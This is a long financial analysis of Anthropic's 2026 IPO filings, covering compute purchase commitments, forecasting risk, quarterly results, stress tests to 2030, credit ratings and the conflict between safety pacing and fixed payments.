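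If better models speed up the research behind the next ones as well as attracting customers, the leader's advantage can grow every year. A company that ordered too little compute in 2026 might then be unable to make up for it in 2028, however much it spent. If better models only attracted customers, a company that was a year behind could raise money, buy more chips and catch up.

The phrase can mean partial or full automation. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts "closing the loop", when AI agents could build and train new models themselves, in an unspecified future year. Its entry for today describes only agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The tasks TechSpot lists from the S-1 fit today's entry.

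Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the paper, which Anthropic published in June. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Both figures measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than research does. Favaro and Clark also described human code review as a new bottleneck and Claude as still weak at choosing what to work on next, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

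The paper also considers a scenario in which the trend continues, compute becomes the main limit on AI progress, and people move into oversight and checking. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling compute alone speeds up research by only 37%. But if AI did all the labor, the extra compute could also run twice as many AI researchers, and the rate of progress would double. Automation therefore makes each additional chip more valuable for research.

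Anthropic told investors on 2 November that full automation might not be needed for a large effect. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards its models require. Rijo quotes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, so it is partly a forecast. It is also hard to measure how much of the acceleration is attributable to AI, because Anthropic's growing research compute speeds up progress too.

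Clark makes a bolder prediction in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), giving a probability of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Most of Anthropic's large contracts run well beyond that date.

### Amodei's earlier warnings about buying too much

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, less than a year before the S-1, Dario Amodei warned about the danger of buying too much compute. He explained that Anthropic had to order compute a year or more before it knew how much it could sell. It would have to turn customers away if it bought too little, but if it bought too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it and could, in the extreme case, go bankrupt. Amodei also suggested that some unnamed competitors were taking too much risk.

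Amodei was more specific in February 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but he would not order compute as if that growth were certain to continue. He said that if the growth came a year late, or revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, a company that had ordered enough compute for the faster growth could go bankrupt.

Anthropic had about $105 billion of purchase and lease commitments at the end of 2025, and more than eight times that amount by November 2026.

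Revenue had kept growing, reaching $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 12 times the figure for a year earlier. Anthropic had also learned the cost of ordering too little compute when it had to rent short-term capacity that quarter, and it had more money to survive a mistake. Amodei had also come to believe that AI was improving much faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in September, he dated the change to roughly that summer.

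Anthropic listed the danger he had described among the risks in the S-1. If it overestimates demand, it could be left paying for expensive capacity it barely uses, while its customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. Mills also reported a warning that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early and threaten its access to compute.

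### An order placed two years ahead

A hypothetical company shows how a modest error in a growth forecast can become a large loss. It has revenue of $10 billion this year and expects revenue to triple each year, to $30 billion in year 1 and $90 billion in year 2. It wants to spend half of its revenue on compute, so it signs take-or-pay contracts that set its compute bill at $45 billion a year for five years, starting in year 2. Earlier orders fixed the year 1 bill at $15 billion. All other costs are 40% of revenue. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

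| | Revenue | Compute bill | Other costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples, year 1 | 30 | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Revenue triples, year 2 | 90 | 45 | 36 | +9 |
| Revenue doubles, year 1 | 20 | 15 | 8 | −3 |
| Revenue doubles, year 2 | 40 | 45 | 16 | −21 |
| Revenue doubles, year 3 | 80 | 45 | 32 | +3 |

If revenue only doubles, the company loses $3 billion in year 1, which looks manageable. But by then it can no longer change its bill for year 2, when compute alone costs more than its revenue. If it orders nothing more and revenue doubles again, it returns to profit in year 3, provided it had $24 billion to cover the losses. If revenue stays at $40 billion instead, it loses $21 billion a year until the contracts end.

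The general rule, with growth written as a multiple such as 3 or 2, is

compute share of revenue = planned share × (expected growth ÷ actual growth)^(years ordered ahead)

In this example, the share is 50% × (3 ÷ 2)², or 112.5%. It would have been 75% if the company had ordered one year ahead, and 169% if it had ordered three years ahead. The annual forecast error is the same in all three cases, but it compounds over more years when the company orders further ahead.

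Ordering too little does less damage in the short run. Suppose the company expects revenue to double and orders $20 billion of compute for year 2, but demand triples. It needs another $25 billion of capacity, which costs $37.5 billion if short-term prices are 50% higher. The company then loses $3.5 billion, a sixth of the loss from ordering too much. If nobody has capacity to sell, the company can serve only $40 billion of the demand. It makes a profit of $4 billion but turns away $50 billion of sales.

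So caution looks better in the company's accounts for the next two or three years. The case for ordering more compute depends on whether the $50 billion goes to a rival. The cautious company loses little if customers wait or come back when capacity arrives. But it may never win them back if a rival spends their money on better models that speed up the rival's research.

Anthropic has more room for error than the company in the example. It treats its compute as a single pool and moves capacity between research, training, internal use and customers, TechSpot reported, so it could use unsold capacity for research. It can also leave some of its contracts early, including the expensive one with SpaceX. But research brings in no money until a better model comes out, and Anthropic would still owe large minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

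### Evidence and forecasts

Anthropic's third quarter is good evidence that ordering compute late is expensive. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, and blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The $5.0 billion is the full cost of the short-term capacity, not the extra cost of buying it late. But Anthropic wrote that such capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and paying just over 11% less for it would have erased the operating loss.

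However, this evidence comes from a time of shortage. If suppliers build more capacity than AI companies need, short-term prices could fall below those in long contracts, and companies that ordered years ahead would be overpaying.

There is also some evidence that more capable models bring in more revenue, but in the third quarter revenue grew much more slowly than compute expense. Mowshowitz attributed the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weak compared with its rivals'. He wrote that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Demand may also be seasonally weak in the summer. If Mowshowitz is right, revenue depends on having better models than competitors, which more compute does not guarantee. When every company doubles its compute, all their models may improve without any gaining an advantage.

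Anthropic says that better models need ever more compute, and few AI researchers would dispute the general relationship. It is harder to determine how much capability each extra billion dollars buys, and Anthropic's statement doesn't quantify this. Whether commitments of $900 billion are sensible or excessive depends on the answer.

The claim that a company short of compute will fall permanently behind is mostly a forecast, and Anthropic's record in 2026 is evidence against the simplest version of it. The company had too little compute to meet demand, yet its revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and in September Karpf described it as winning the AI race. A shortage may do more damage once AI does most of the research, but that had not happened when Anthropic signed the contracts.

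### Fixed payments and the freedom to slow down

In September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the strength of this argument, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On the first day of trading, he called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions" at the company, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). He compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go 60 miles per hour and could now go 200, but chooses 90 and uses the rest of the capacity to build the model "in the right way". Since 90 is still 50% faster than 60, his plan doesn't imply buying less compute.

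Critics doubt that a company with such large bills is free to slow down. In June, months before the S-1 became public, the newsletter Memorandum argued that an AI company that stops committing to new infrastructure "does not pause gracefully". It argued that such a company falls behind, loses customers and staff, and eventually can no longer afford the safety research that it paused for. In October, Mills warned that pressure from investors to outdo competitors could increasingly clash with Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic itself warned in the S-1 that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

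Anthropic needs growing revenue to pay its compute bills, which rise every year. The payments alone are not a reason to avoid slowing down, since Anthropic owes the minimums either way. In the example above, a safety pause that cut growth from tripling to doubling would cause the same $21 billion loss as a bad forecast. Without the contracts, the same pause would lower both sales and the compute bill.

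Anthropic's founders have considerable protection from shareholders. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, a company the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements don't protect Anthropic from landlords, lenders and cloud suppliers, who can enforce their contracts regardless of how shareholders vote.

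A pause could also be very short. The critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and then plans to use its lead over competitors to pause for safety research. The essay estimates that this lead may be less than a month. Anthropic could easily cover a month of payments from its cash, since those due in the 12 months after 30 September average $5.9 billion a month. If the estimate is right, competitors would catch up long before the contracts forced Anthropic to end a pause.

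Anthropic's main reply is that slowing down while competitors continue would not make anyone safer. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that a company that pauses alone leaves the lead to developers with weaker protections. GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely agreed that the problem was real and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

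In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic takes the same position in the S-1. It will let independent evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

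*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Karpf, responding to the September essay, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the companies that profit from the race decide its pace. Amodei's proposed laws would partly answer this objection by giving governments a say.

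An industry-wide slowdown would only partly answer the objection about fixed payments. Anthropic could slow down without losing customers to a faster-moving competitor, but its sales might still grow more slowly than it had planned when it ordered the compute. A speed limit on automated research would also weaken one of its main reasons for ordering so much. Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. If every AI company needed less capacity, prices would probably fall, and Anthropic would find it harder to resell what it could not use.

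## 2 and 10 November 2026: the amended filings and the $900 billion total

In an amendment to its prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, higher than most outsiders' totals. It also reported an operating loss for the third quarter, which it blamed partly on compute it had bought at short notice.

### What the $895.4 billion includes

The total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals that Anthropic signed after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Rijo noted that the company reviewed events up to 2 November for its accounts, so the total should include October agreements.

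With the higher minimum for Google, the seven suppliers in The Culled Criterion's count account for about $643 billion of the $895.4 billion total, leaving about $252 billion. Nolan reported that much of the total relates to Anthropic Direct, the leasing program. The $643 billion already includes the Broadcom chip leases, so the remaining $252 billion is probably mostly building rent and power payments.

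Some of the total is for smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that the prospectus does not name. The firm compared the amended prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and landlords, and counted 18 business relationships. The two sides named each other in only four, so nobody outside Anthropic can rebuild the total contract by contract.

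The total is also hard to compare with the $518 billion in the September draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) notes that the draft covered six partners over roughly a decade. The $377 billion difference therefore comes partly from a wider count and partly from new contracts.

On 10 November Anthropic raised the total by $5.5 billion, or 0.6%, to $900.9 billion. It priced the shares on 18 November, before the final prospectus was available (Anthropic, 2026). The latest press reports still give the total as $900.9 billion. A final prospectus normally repeats the last amendment and adds the price, so it is unlikely to change the total much.

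### Payment dates

On 2 November Anthropic expected $447.5 billion of the commitments to fall before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Substantially all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes reports 10 November figures of $451.6 billion and $70.7 billion. The table splits both totals into separate periods, in billions of dollars.

| Period | 2 November | 10 November | Average per year, 10 November |
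|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 | 30 |
| **Total** | **895.4** | **900.9** | |

Payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030, at about $117 billion a year. That is roughly three times Anthropic's annualized compute expense for the third quarter of 2026. Several large contracts overlap in those years, including the Broadcom leases, the Nscale deal and, if it continues, the SpaceX deal.

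After 2030 the average drops to $30 billion a year, but only because the contracts run out. Anthropic will presumably sign new ones long before then, so the schedule is a poor forecast of its spending in the 2030s.

If the minimum payments in the large cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are spread evenly over each contract, they account for about $118 billion of the $449 billion due after 2030, or about a quarter. Most of the rest is probably for leases.

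The headline total also combines payments due almost 20 years apart. The present value of the $895.4 billion would be about $540 billion if payments were even within each period and discounted at 9%, the interest rate on Broadcom's loan to Anthropic. The actual present value is probably somewhat higher, since more of the post-2030 payments should fall early in that period than late.

### Commitments that depend on conditions

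About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total belongs to arrangements that someone can still terminate, or that will start only if certain conditions are met. That leaves $681.6 billion without such a qualification. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months is conditional. In billions of dollars, the split is as follows:

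| | First 12 months | Later | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not conditional | 65.5 | 616.1 | 681.6 | 76% |
| Conditional | 4.3 | 209.5 | 213.8 | 24% |
| **Anthropic's total** | **69.8** | **825.6** | **895.4** | **100%** |
| Expected payments outside the total | – | – | 150 to 175 | – |

Anthropic left the last row out because those contracts don't fix a dollar amount. Sean attributes $125 billion to $150 billion of that row to TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. The remaining $25 billion or so may be the AMD deal, which the September draft put at more than $20 billion. If everything goes ahead, Anthropic will pay $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion, based on the 10 November total.

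The conditional $213.8 billion doesn't seem to be the money for SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, although their contracts have the loosest terms and total about $206 billion. The payments for the first 12 months don't match. Anthropic could leave both SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027. If it stayed, June to September would cost about $12.4 billion, nearly three times the $4.3 billion of conditional payments for the full 12 months.

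So the later SpaceX payments are either in the unconditional $681.6 billion or missing from the total. Anthropic may have counted only the termination rights it could already exercise in November, and its rights under the SpaceX agreements begin in 2027. If so, the $681.6 billion includes as much as $100 billion that Anthropic could avoid by giving notice, and the amount it can't avoid is closer to $580 billion.

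If SpaceX is not in the conditional part, Nscale and Lambda make up about $85 billion of it. The remaining $128 billion or so is most likely for data centers and power plants whose developers still need something before they can start.

Even the contracts that are "not conditional" bind Anthropic only as long as the suppliers meet their obligations. For example, Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that is late.

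### When a supplier cannot deliver

The conditions include the supplier's ability to obtain financing, secure a site and get regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital. If a supplier fails to meet them, the contract may end. Anthropic also warned that some suppliers rely on outside money to buy chips and develop sites. If that money becomes unavailable or more expensive, the capacity could arrive late, be smaller than planned or never arrive, or the parties might have to change the terms.

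If a supplier due to provide $2 billion of compute a year for five years could not borrow enough to buy the chips, Anthropic's commitments would fall by $10 billion. Its accounts would look safer, but its customers and researchers would still be waiting for the capacity. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic typically secures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a replacement under a long contract could take another 18 months. If short-term compute costs 50% more, Anthropic would pay $4.5 billion for those 18 months instead of $3 billion.

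How much this matters depends on why the lenders withdrew. If they withdrew because demand for AI had weakened, Anthropic would probably need less compute, and because its contracts were conditional, it would avoid payments that it might struggle to make. But lenders can also withdraw because interest rates have risen or because they already hold too much data center debt. Demand for Claude might then be as strong as ever. Several suppliers could fail at once, and AI companies would all be looking for replacements in the same short-term market, which would push up the price.

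This is unlikely to affect the first 12 months much, because only 6% of the payments in that period are conditional, compared with about a quarter of those after September 2027.

### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, but its operating expenses rose 65%, to $17.5 billion. This led to an operating loss of $567 million, following a $974 million profit. The company attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and the $2.0 billion charge for donation matching.

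Under the matching program, Anthropic adds to its employees' charitable donations. The charge used no cash, probably because the company gives shares. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter, even with all the short-term compute. The change from profit to loss is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had ordered too little compute.

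Adjusted operating income, which excludes that charge, is better evidence. It was $2.46 billion, according to EconoTimes, slightly more than in the second quarter, but it fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Nolan attributed the fall largely to the short-term compute. The table shows, in cents, where each dollar of revenue went.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 48 | 58 |
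| Other costs, except the two items below | 33 | 27 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **19** | **15** |
| Stock-based pay and charitable charges | 11 | 18 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **8** | **−3** |

Anthropic spent an extra ten cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, or about $1.7 billion over the quarter. Its other costs grew more slowly than revenue, which offset more than half of that increase. If they had grown as fast as revenue, the adjusted margin would have fallen to about 9%.

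Of the $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion again came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

### Running out of capacity

According to Zinner, Anthropic explained in the prospectus that its revenue in the first half of 2026 had grown faster than the cost of the computing capacity it had already committed to. While it had spare chips under contract, serving another customer added little to its compute bill.

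Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes the third quarter as partly a scheduling problem, because customers can be ready to use a model before the provider's cheaper contracted capacity is available. Once its existing chips are full, the provider can serve those customers with more expensive compute, but it earns less on each extra sale.

Compute usually has to be ordered 12 to 18 months ahead, so Anthropic would have had to order compute for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. Its quarterly revenue rose from $376 million to $1.38 billion in that period. To order the right amount, it would have had to foresee revenue growing at least 12-fold by the third quarter of 2026, or 45-fold if it ordered at the start of 2025, so the shortage seems more like bad luck in forecasting than carelessness.

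Anthropic had also chosen to risk a shortage. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand disappoints. Demand would exceed a 10th-percentile scenario nine times out of ten, so a company that orders compute for one should expect to run short in most years and buy the rest at short notice, paying extra in exchange for a lower risk of ordering too much.

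### The price of short-term compute

Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" but does not give a percentage, though the SpaceX deal allows a rough estimate. Much of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX, since the original fee of $1.25 billion a month comes to $3.75 billion for the quarter and either side could leave the contract at fairly short notice.

That fee paid for about 325,000 chips at two sites. If they all use as much power as those at the first site, SpaceX was charging about $34 million per megawatt a year. Nscale's six-year contract works out at $16.3 million, about half as much. The real difference is probably smaller, because the first site has more than the 300 megawatts assumed here and newer chips tend to draw more power. SpaceX could also deliver within weeks, while Nscale's first chips are due in late 2027.

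The table shows how much of the $5.0 billion was extra cost at three possible premiums. The last column gives the point at which ordering in advance becomes cheaper.

| Premium over long-contract price | Extra cost in the third quarter | Ordering in advance is cheaper if the chance of needing the compute is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 80% |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 67% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 50% |

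If the premium was 50%, the extra cost equals the whole ten-cent rise in compute spending per dollar of revenue. This fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove that the premium was 50%. Excluding short-term capacity, compute cost about $4.9 billion in the third quarter, less than the total compute bill for the second, so Anthropic was probably already buying some short-term capacity in the spring.

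The last column comes from a standard problem in economics, in which a newspaper seller has to decide each morning how many papers to buy. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 under a long contract and $1 + *p* at short notice. If Anthropic orders the unit in advance, it pays $1 whether or not it needs it. If it waits, it pays $1 + *p* when it needs the unit and nothing when it doesn't. Ordering in advance is cheaper on average when

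chance of needing the unit > 1 ÷ (1 + *p*)

If Anthropic orders enough for a 10th-percentile scenario, there is a 90% chance that it will also need the next unit, which is above the threshold at all three premiums. On price alone, it should have ordered enough for the 33rd percentile at a premium of 50%, and enough for the median at 100%. The case for ordering more is stronger if short-term compute is sometimes unavailable at any price, because Anthropic then loses the sale.

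The calculation leaves out the risk of bankruptcy that worried Amodei. It also assumes Anthropic can choose afresh each time, whereas a long contract commits the company to years of payments, including years when short-term compute may be cheap.

Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors capacity under Anthropic Direct will replace short-term compute as that capacity comes online. In the meantime, spending on expensive compute will probably rise. The SpaceX agreements alone will cost about $9.3 billion a quarter once all their capacity is online.

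At a 50% premium, a year of compute purchases like those in the third quarter would cost Anthropic about $7 billion more than the same compute under long contracts. Ordering too much could soon cost more. In 2028, when payments should average about $117 billion a year, leaving a tenth of the capacity idle would waste nearly $12 billion, and most of the contracts would require Anthropic to keep paying for that capacity the following year.

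## November and December 2026: whether the commitments can be paid

Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the capacity, but most of its revenue depends on how much its customers use. Usage-based fees brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of revenue. Kahn reported from the S-1 that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also told them to expect its growth rate to decline.

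### What customers have promised

On 30 June, Anthropic had signed customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, which was less than its revenue in the quarter that had just ended. It also had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, so it had about four cents of contracted revenue for every dollar it had committed to spend. Including leases that had not yet started, it had less than two cents.

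Sales are likely to exceed the $10.8 billion, which leaves out whatever customers buy beyond their minimums. Parekh counts more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and roughly 1,900 that spend at least $1 million. If a few thousand customers cut back for unrelated reasons, other customers' growth would mostly offset the loss. The danger is that a single event, such as a competitor releasing a better or cheaper model, gives thousands of customers a reason to leave in the same month.

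Anthropic has been moving large customers to noncancelable multiyear contracts, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. If there is an 80% chance that a customer will spend $1 million next year and a 20% chance that it will spend nothing, Anthropic can expect $800,000 on average. A fixed contract at a 15% discount brings in $850,000 for certain. Anthropic gives up $150,000 if the customer would have stayed anyway, but a company with large fixed bills has good reason to accept that. These contracts last only a few years, however, so they cover only part of the period in which Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon, which run until 2033 and 2036 respectively.

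### Cash and the share sale

Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, a broader measure that includes undrawn credit, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

The share sale then added nearly as much again. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83, or $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold 956.4 million of them for $79.4 billion, and existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million for just under $2 billion, or 2.4% of the base offering. The banks also bought extra shares under their option, all from Anthropic, for another $12.2 billion.

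The banks charged a small underwriting discount of about 56 cents a share, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which found the figure in the final prospectus. That comes to roughly $620 million on the shares Anthropic sold.

On the same day, Anthropic closed a private sale of $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, most of them direct suppliers. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. They paid the public price, and the banks took no discount. The sale is another case of suppliers financing a customer, but it makes up only a tenth of the money described below.

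| Source | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, 30 September | 146.6 |
| Public share sale, after the banks' discount | 91.0 |
| Private share sale to suppliers | 26.0 |
| **Total** | **263.6** |

The total leaves out further money that suppliers have offered, such as the Broadcom notes that Anthropic can use to defer chip rent. It also leaves out cash from operations, which came to $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 after Anthropic had paid its compute bills for the period. At that pace, operations would cover about a ninth of the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. This comparison overstates the gap because compute bills have already been subtracted from the $3.9 billion, so a fairer test starts from revenue.

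### A stress test to the end of 2030

If revenue stays at its third-quarter level, Anthropic will take in $67.8 billion over those 12 months, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it is due to pay. From October 2027 to December 2030 the payments average about $117 billion a year.

Revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and cloud platforms' fees. In the third quarter these other costs were 27% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. If that share holds, Anthropic breaks even when compute costs 73% of revenue, or when it earns $1.37 for every dollar it spends on compute. The table shows the revenue needed at that level and at three others, in billions of dollars.

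| Revenue per compute dollar | Share of revenue left over | October 2026 to September 2027 | Each year, October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | −27% | 71 | 117 |
| $1.37 | 0% | 97 | 161 |
| $1.50 | 6% | 106 | 176 |
| $2.00 | 23% | 141 | 234 |

To break even, Anthropic's revenue has to average 43% above its third-quarter level in the first 12 months and about 2.4 times that level in the later years. Anthropic earned $1.71 per dollar of compute in the third quarter, so the ratio could fall somewhat and revenue would still cover compute.

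Goldman Sachs forecasts revenue of about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027 (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). Anthropic's revenue through September was $33.2 billion, which leaves $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter, only about 10% more than in the third. Growth would then have to rise to about 25% a quarter for revenue to reach $136 billion in 2027. At that rate, Anthropic would bring in roughly $109 billion in the first 12 months, or $1.54 per dollar of payments due, enough to cover its costs. But $136 billion is less than the $161 billion it needs each year from late 2027. Goldman was one of the two lead banks on the share sale, so its forecast is not independent. Needham, an investment bank that did not work on the sale, expects almost the same growth.

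Savings can fill a gap for a while. The money left at the end of 2030 is

money left = starting funds + revenue − other costs − compute payments

where the starting funds are the $263.6 billion and the payments total $451.6 billion. The next table applies this to several cases, again in billions of dollars.

| What happens after September 2026 | Revenue a year | Payments | Money left at the end of 2030 |
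|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue follows Goldman's forecast through 2027, then stops growing | 109, then 136 | 452 | 214 |
| Revenue never grows again | 68 | 452 | 23 |
| No growth, and half the conditional contracts lapse | 68 | 359 | 116 |
| No growth, and the SpaceX agreements end in May 2027 | 68 | 352 | 123 |
| Revenue falls by a third and stays there | 45 | 452 | −74 |
| Revenue falls by a third, and the SpaceX agreements end in May 2027 | 45 | 352 | 26 |

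Surprisingly, the second row shows that Anthropic could still just about pay every bill on its schedule through 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. After that, the contracts it has already signed cost an average of $30 billion a year, less than the roughly $50 billion that flat revenue would leave after other costs. The dangerous period is therefore late 2027 to 2030.

A lasting fall in revenue is much more serious. In the fifth row, other costs stay at their third-quarter level in dollars, as they might if Anthropic had to cut its prices by a third and customers bought no more than before. The money would run out in early 2030. Usage of Claude would have to rise by 50% to make up for such a price cut. Anthropic could probably serve the extra usage without a larger compute bill, because serving customers takes up a minority of its capacity, but it would have to move chips away from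 research.

Ending the SpaceX agreements would save Anthropic about $100 billion, assuming that its total includes them at full term, and that would be enough to survive the fall in revenue. The saving from conditional contracts is less certain. According to the final prospectus, $186.2 billion of commitments carry conditions or termination rights, but most of the dates are unknown, so the table is based on an assumption that half of the money is due before 2031.

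The conditional part has also shrunk since 2 November, when it was $213.8 billion, while the total has grown by $5.5 billion. The part without such conditions has therefore grown by $33 billion, to $714.7 billion. Either some suppliers met their conditions or firm contracts replaced conditional ones. In both cases, Anthropic has less room to withdraw than it appeared to have in the first amended filing.

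These cases leave out taxes, interest and acquisitions, and they count undrawn credit as cash. More importantly, they assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has ordered, and if it signed nothing new for four years, it would probably be losing customers to competitors that had. The no-growth case shows that Anthropic has time to react to a slowdown if it stops adding commitments soon after the slowdown begins.

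### Borrowing with a rating below investment grade

Anthropic could also borrow. Apart from convertible notes, it had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June. The price of its bonds will depend heavily on its credit rating, which is an agency's grade of how likely it is to repay. On the S&P and Fitch scale, ratings of BBB− and above are investment grade, while BB+ and below are speculative, or "junk".

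The first known rating, BB+, falls just below that line. The agency KBRA gave it to Anthropic in June for the small part of the AI XPV chip financing that Broadcom had not guaranteed, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许超 [Xu Chao], 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. KBRA did not receive figures for free cash flow or earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Its analysts had to estimate them, and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating also came months before the share sale, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's finances in December.

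The investment firm Blackstone, the anchor investor in a new $63 billion chip financing, had told its partners for months to expect an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. In late October it told them that a rating in the BB range or above was more likely, according to *“黑色星期五”的导火索* (凤凰网, 2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times. By 23 November managers of large bond funds also expected a BB rating, Radar Digital reported, even though Anthropic had raised $117 billion in the meantime. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, whose ratings matter most for borrowing costs, had not yet published theirs.

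A BB rating would raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. In the AI XPV deal, lenders charged about 2.75 percentage points more on the debt that Broadcom did not guarantee. If Anthropic borrowed $50 billion and paid that full difference, it would pay about $1.4 billion more in interest a year, just over 1% of its average annual payments after September 2027.

Losing access to lenders would matter more. Many insurers and pension funds must hold mainly investment-grade debt, and the US market for such corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion. Buyers of lower-rated debt are fewer and tend to withdraw when markets fall, which is when Anthropic would most need them. An investment-grade rating from two of the three large agencies could also release Anthropic from some guarantees and restrictions on its credit line.

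The rating also affects Anthropic's suppliers, because lenders to a new data center consider whether its tenant can pay the rent. Smaller suppliers already had trouble before the listing. Patience reported that Lambda had missed the deadline for its lease, so Anthropic may now terminate most of that contract, and that Nscale had not yet found its financing. Nvidia said that its support for such companies would be "disciplined and selective". The unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a larger company of the same kind, yielded around 15%. The third row of the stress test shows what Anthropic would save if such suppliers failed, but not the revenue it would lose without their chips.

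### The critics

Scherer asked the SEC to block the listing, arguing mainly that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses if Anthropic could not pay. Scherer counted at least $582 billion of noncancelable commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, and regards these contracts as debts in practice.

Scherer's figure of $582 billion seems too high. It is exactly the sum of the 2 November minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft ($276 billion), the Broadcom leases ($161 billion), AMD ($20 billion) and the TPUs due from 2028 ($125 billion). The last two have no fixed price, and Anthropic seems to have left both out of its own total. Without them, Scherer's figure would be $437 billion.

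The commitments are also only partly like debt. A borrower has already received the money it owes, while Anthropic will receive compute in return for its payments and can refuse to pay a supplier that does not deliver. In a slump, though, the difference would be small, because Anthropic would still owe minimum payments for capacity that nobody wants to use and that is therefore worth little.

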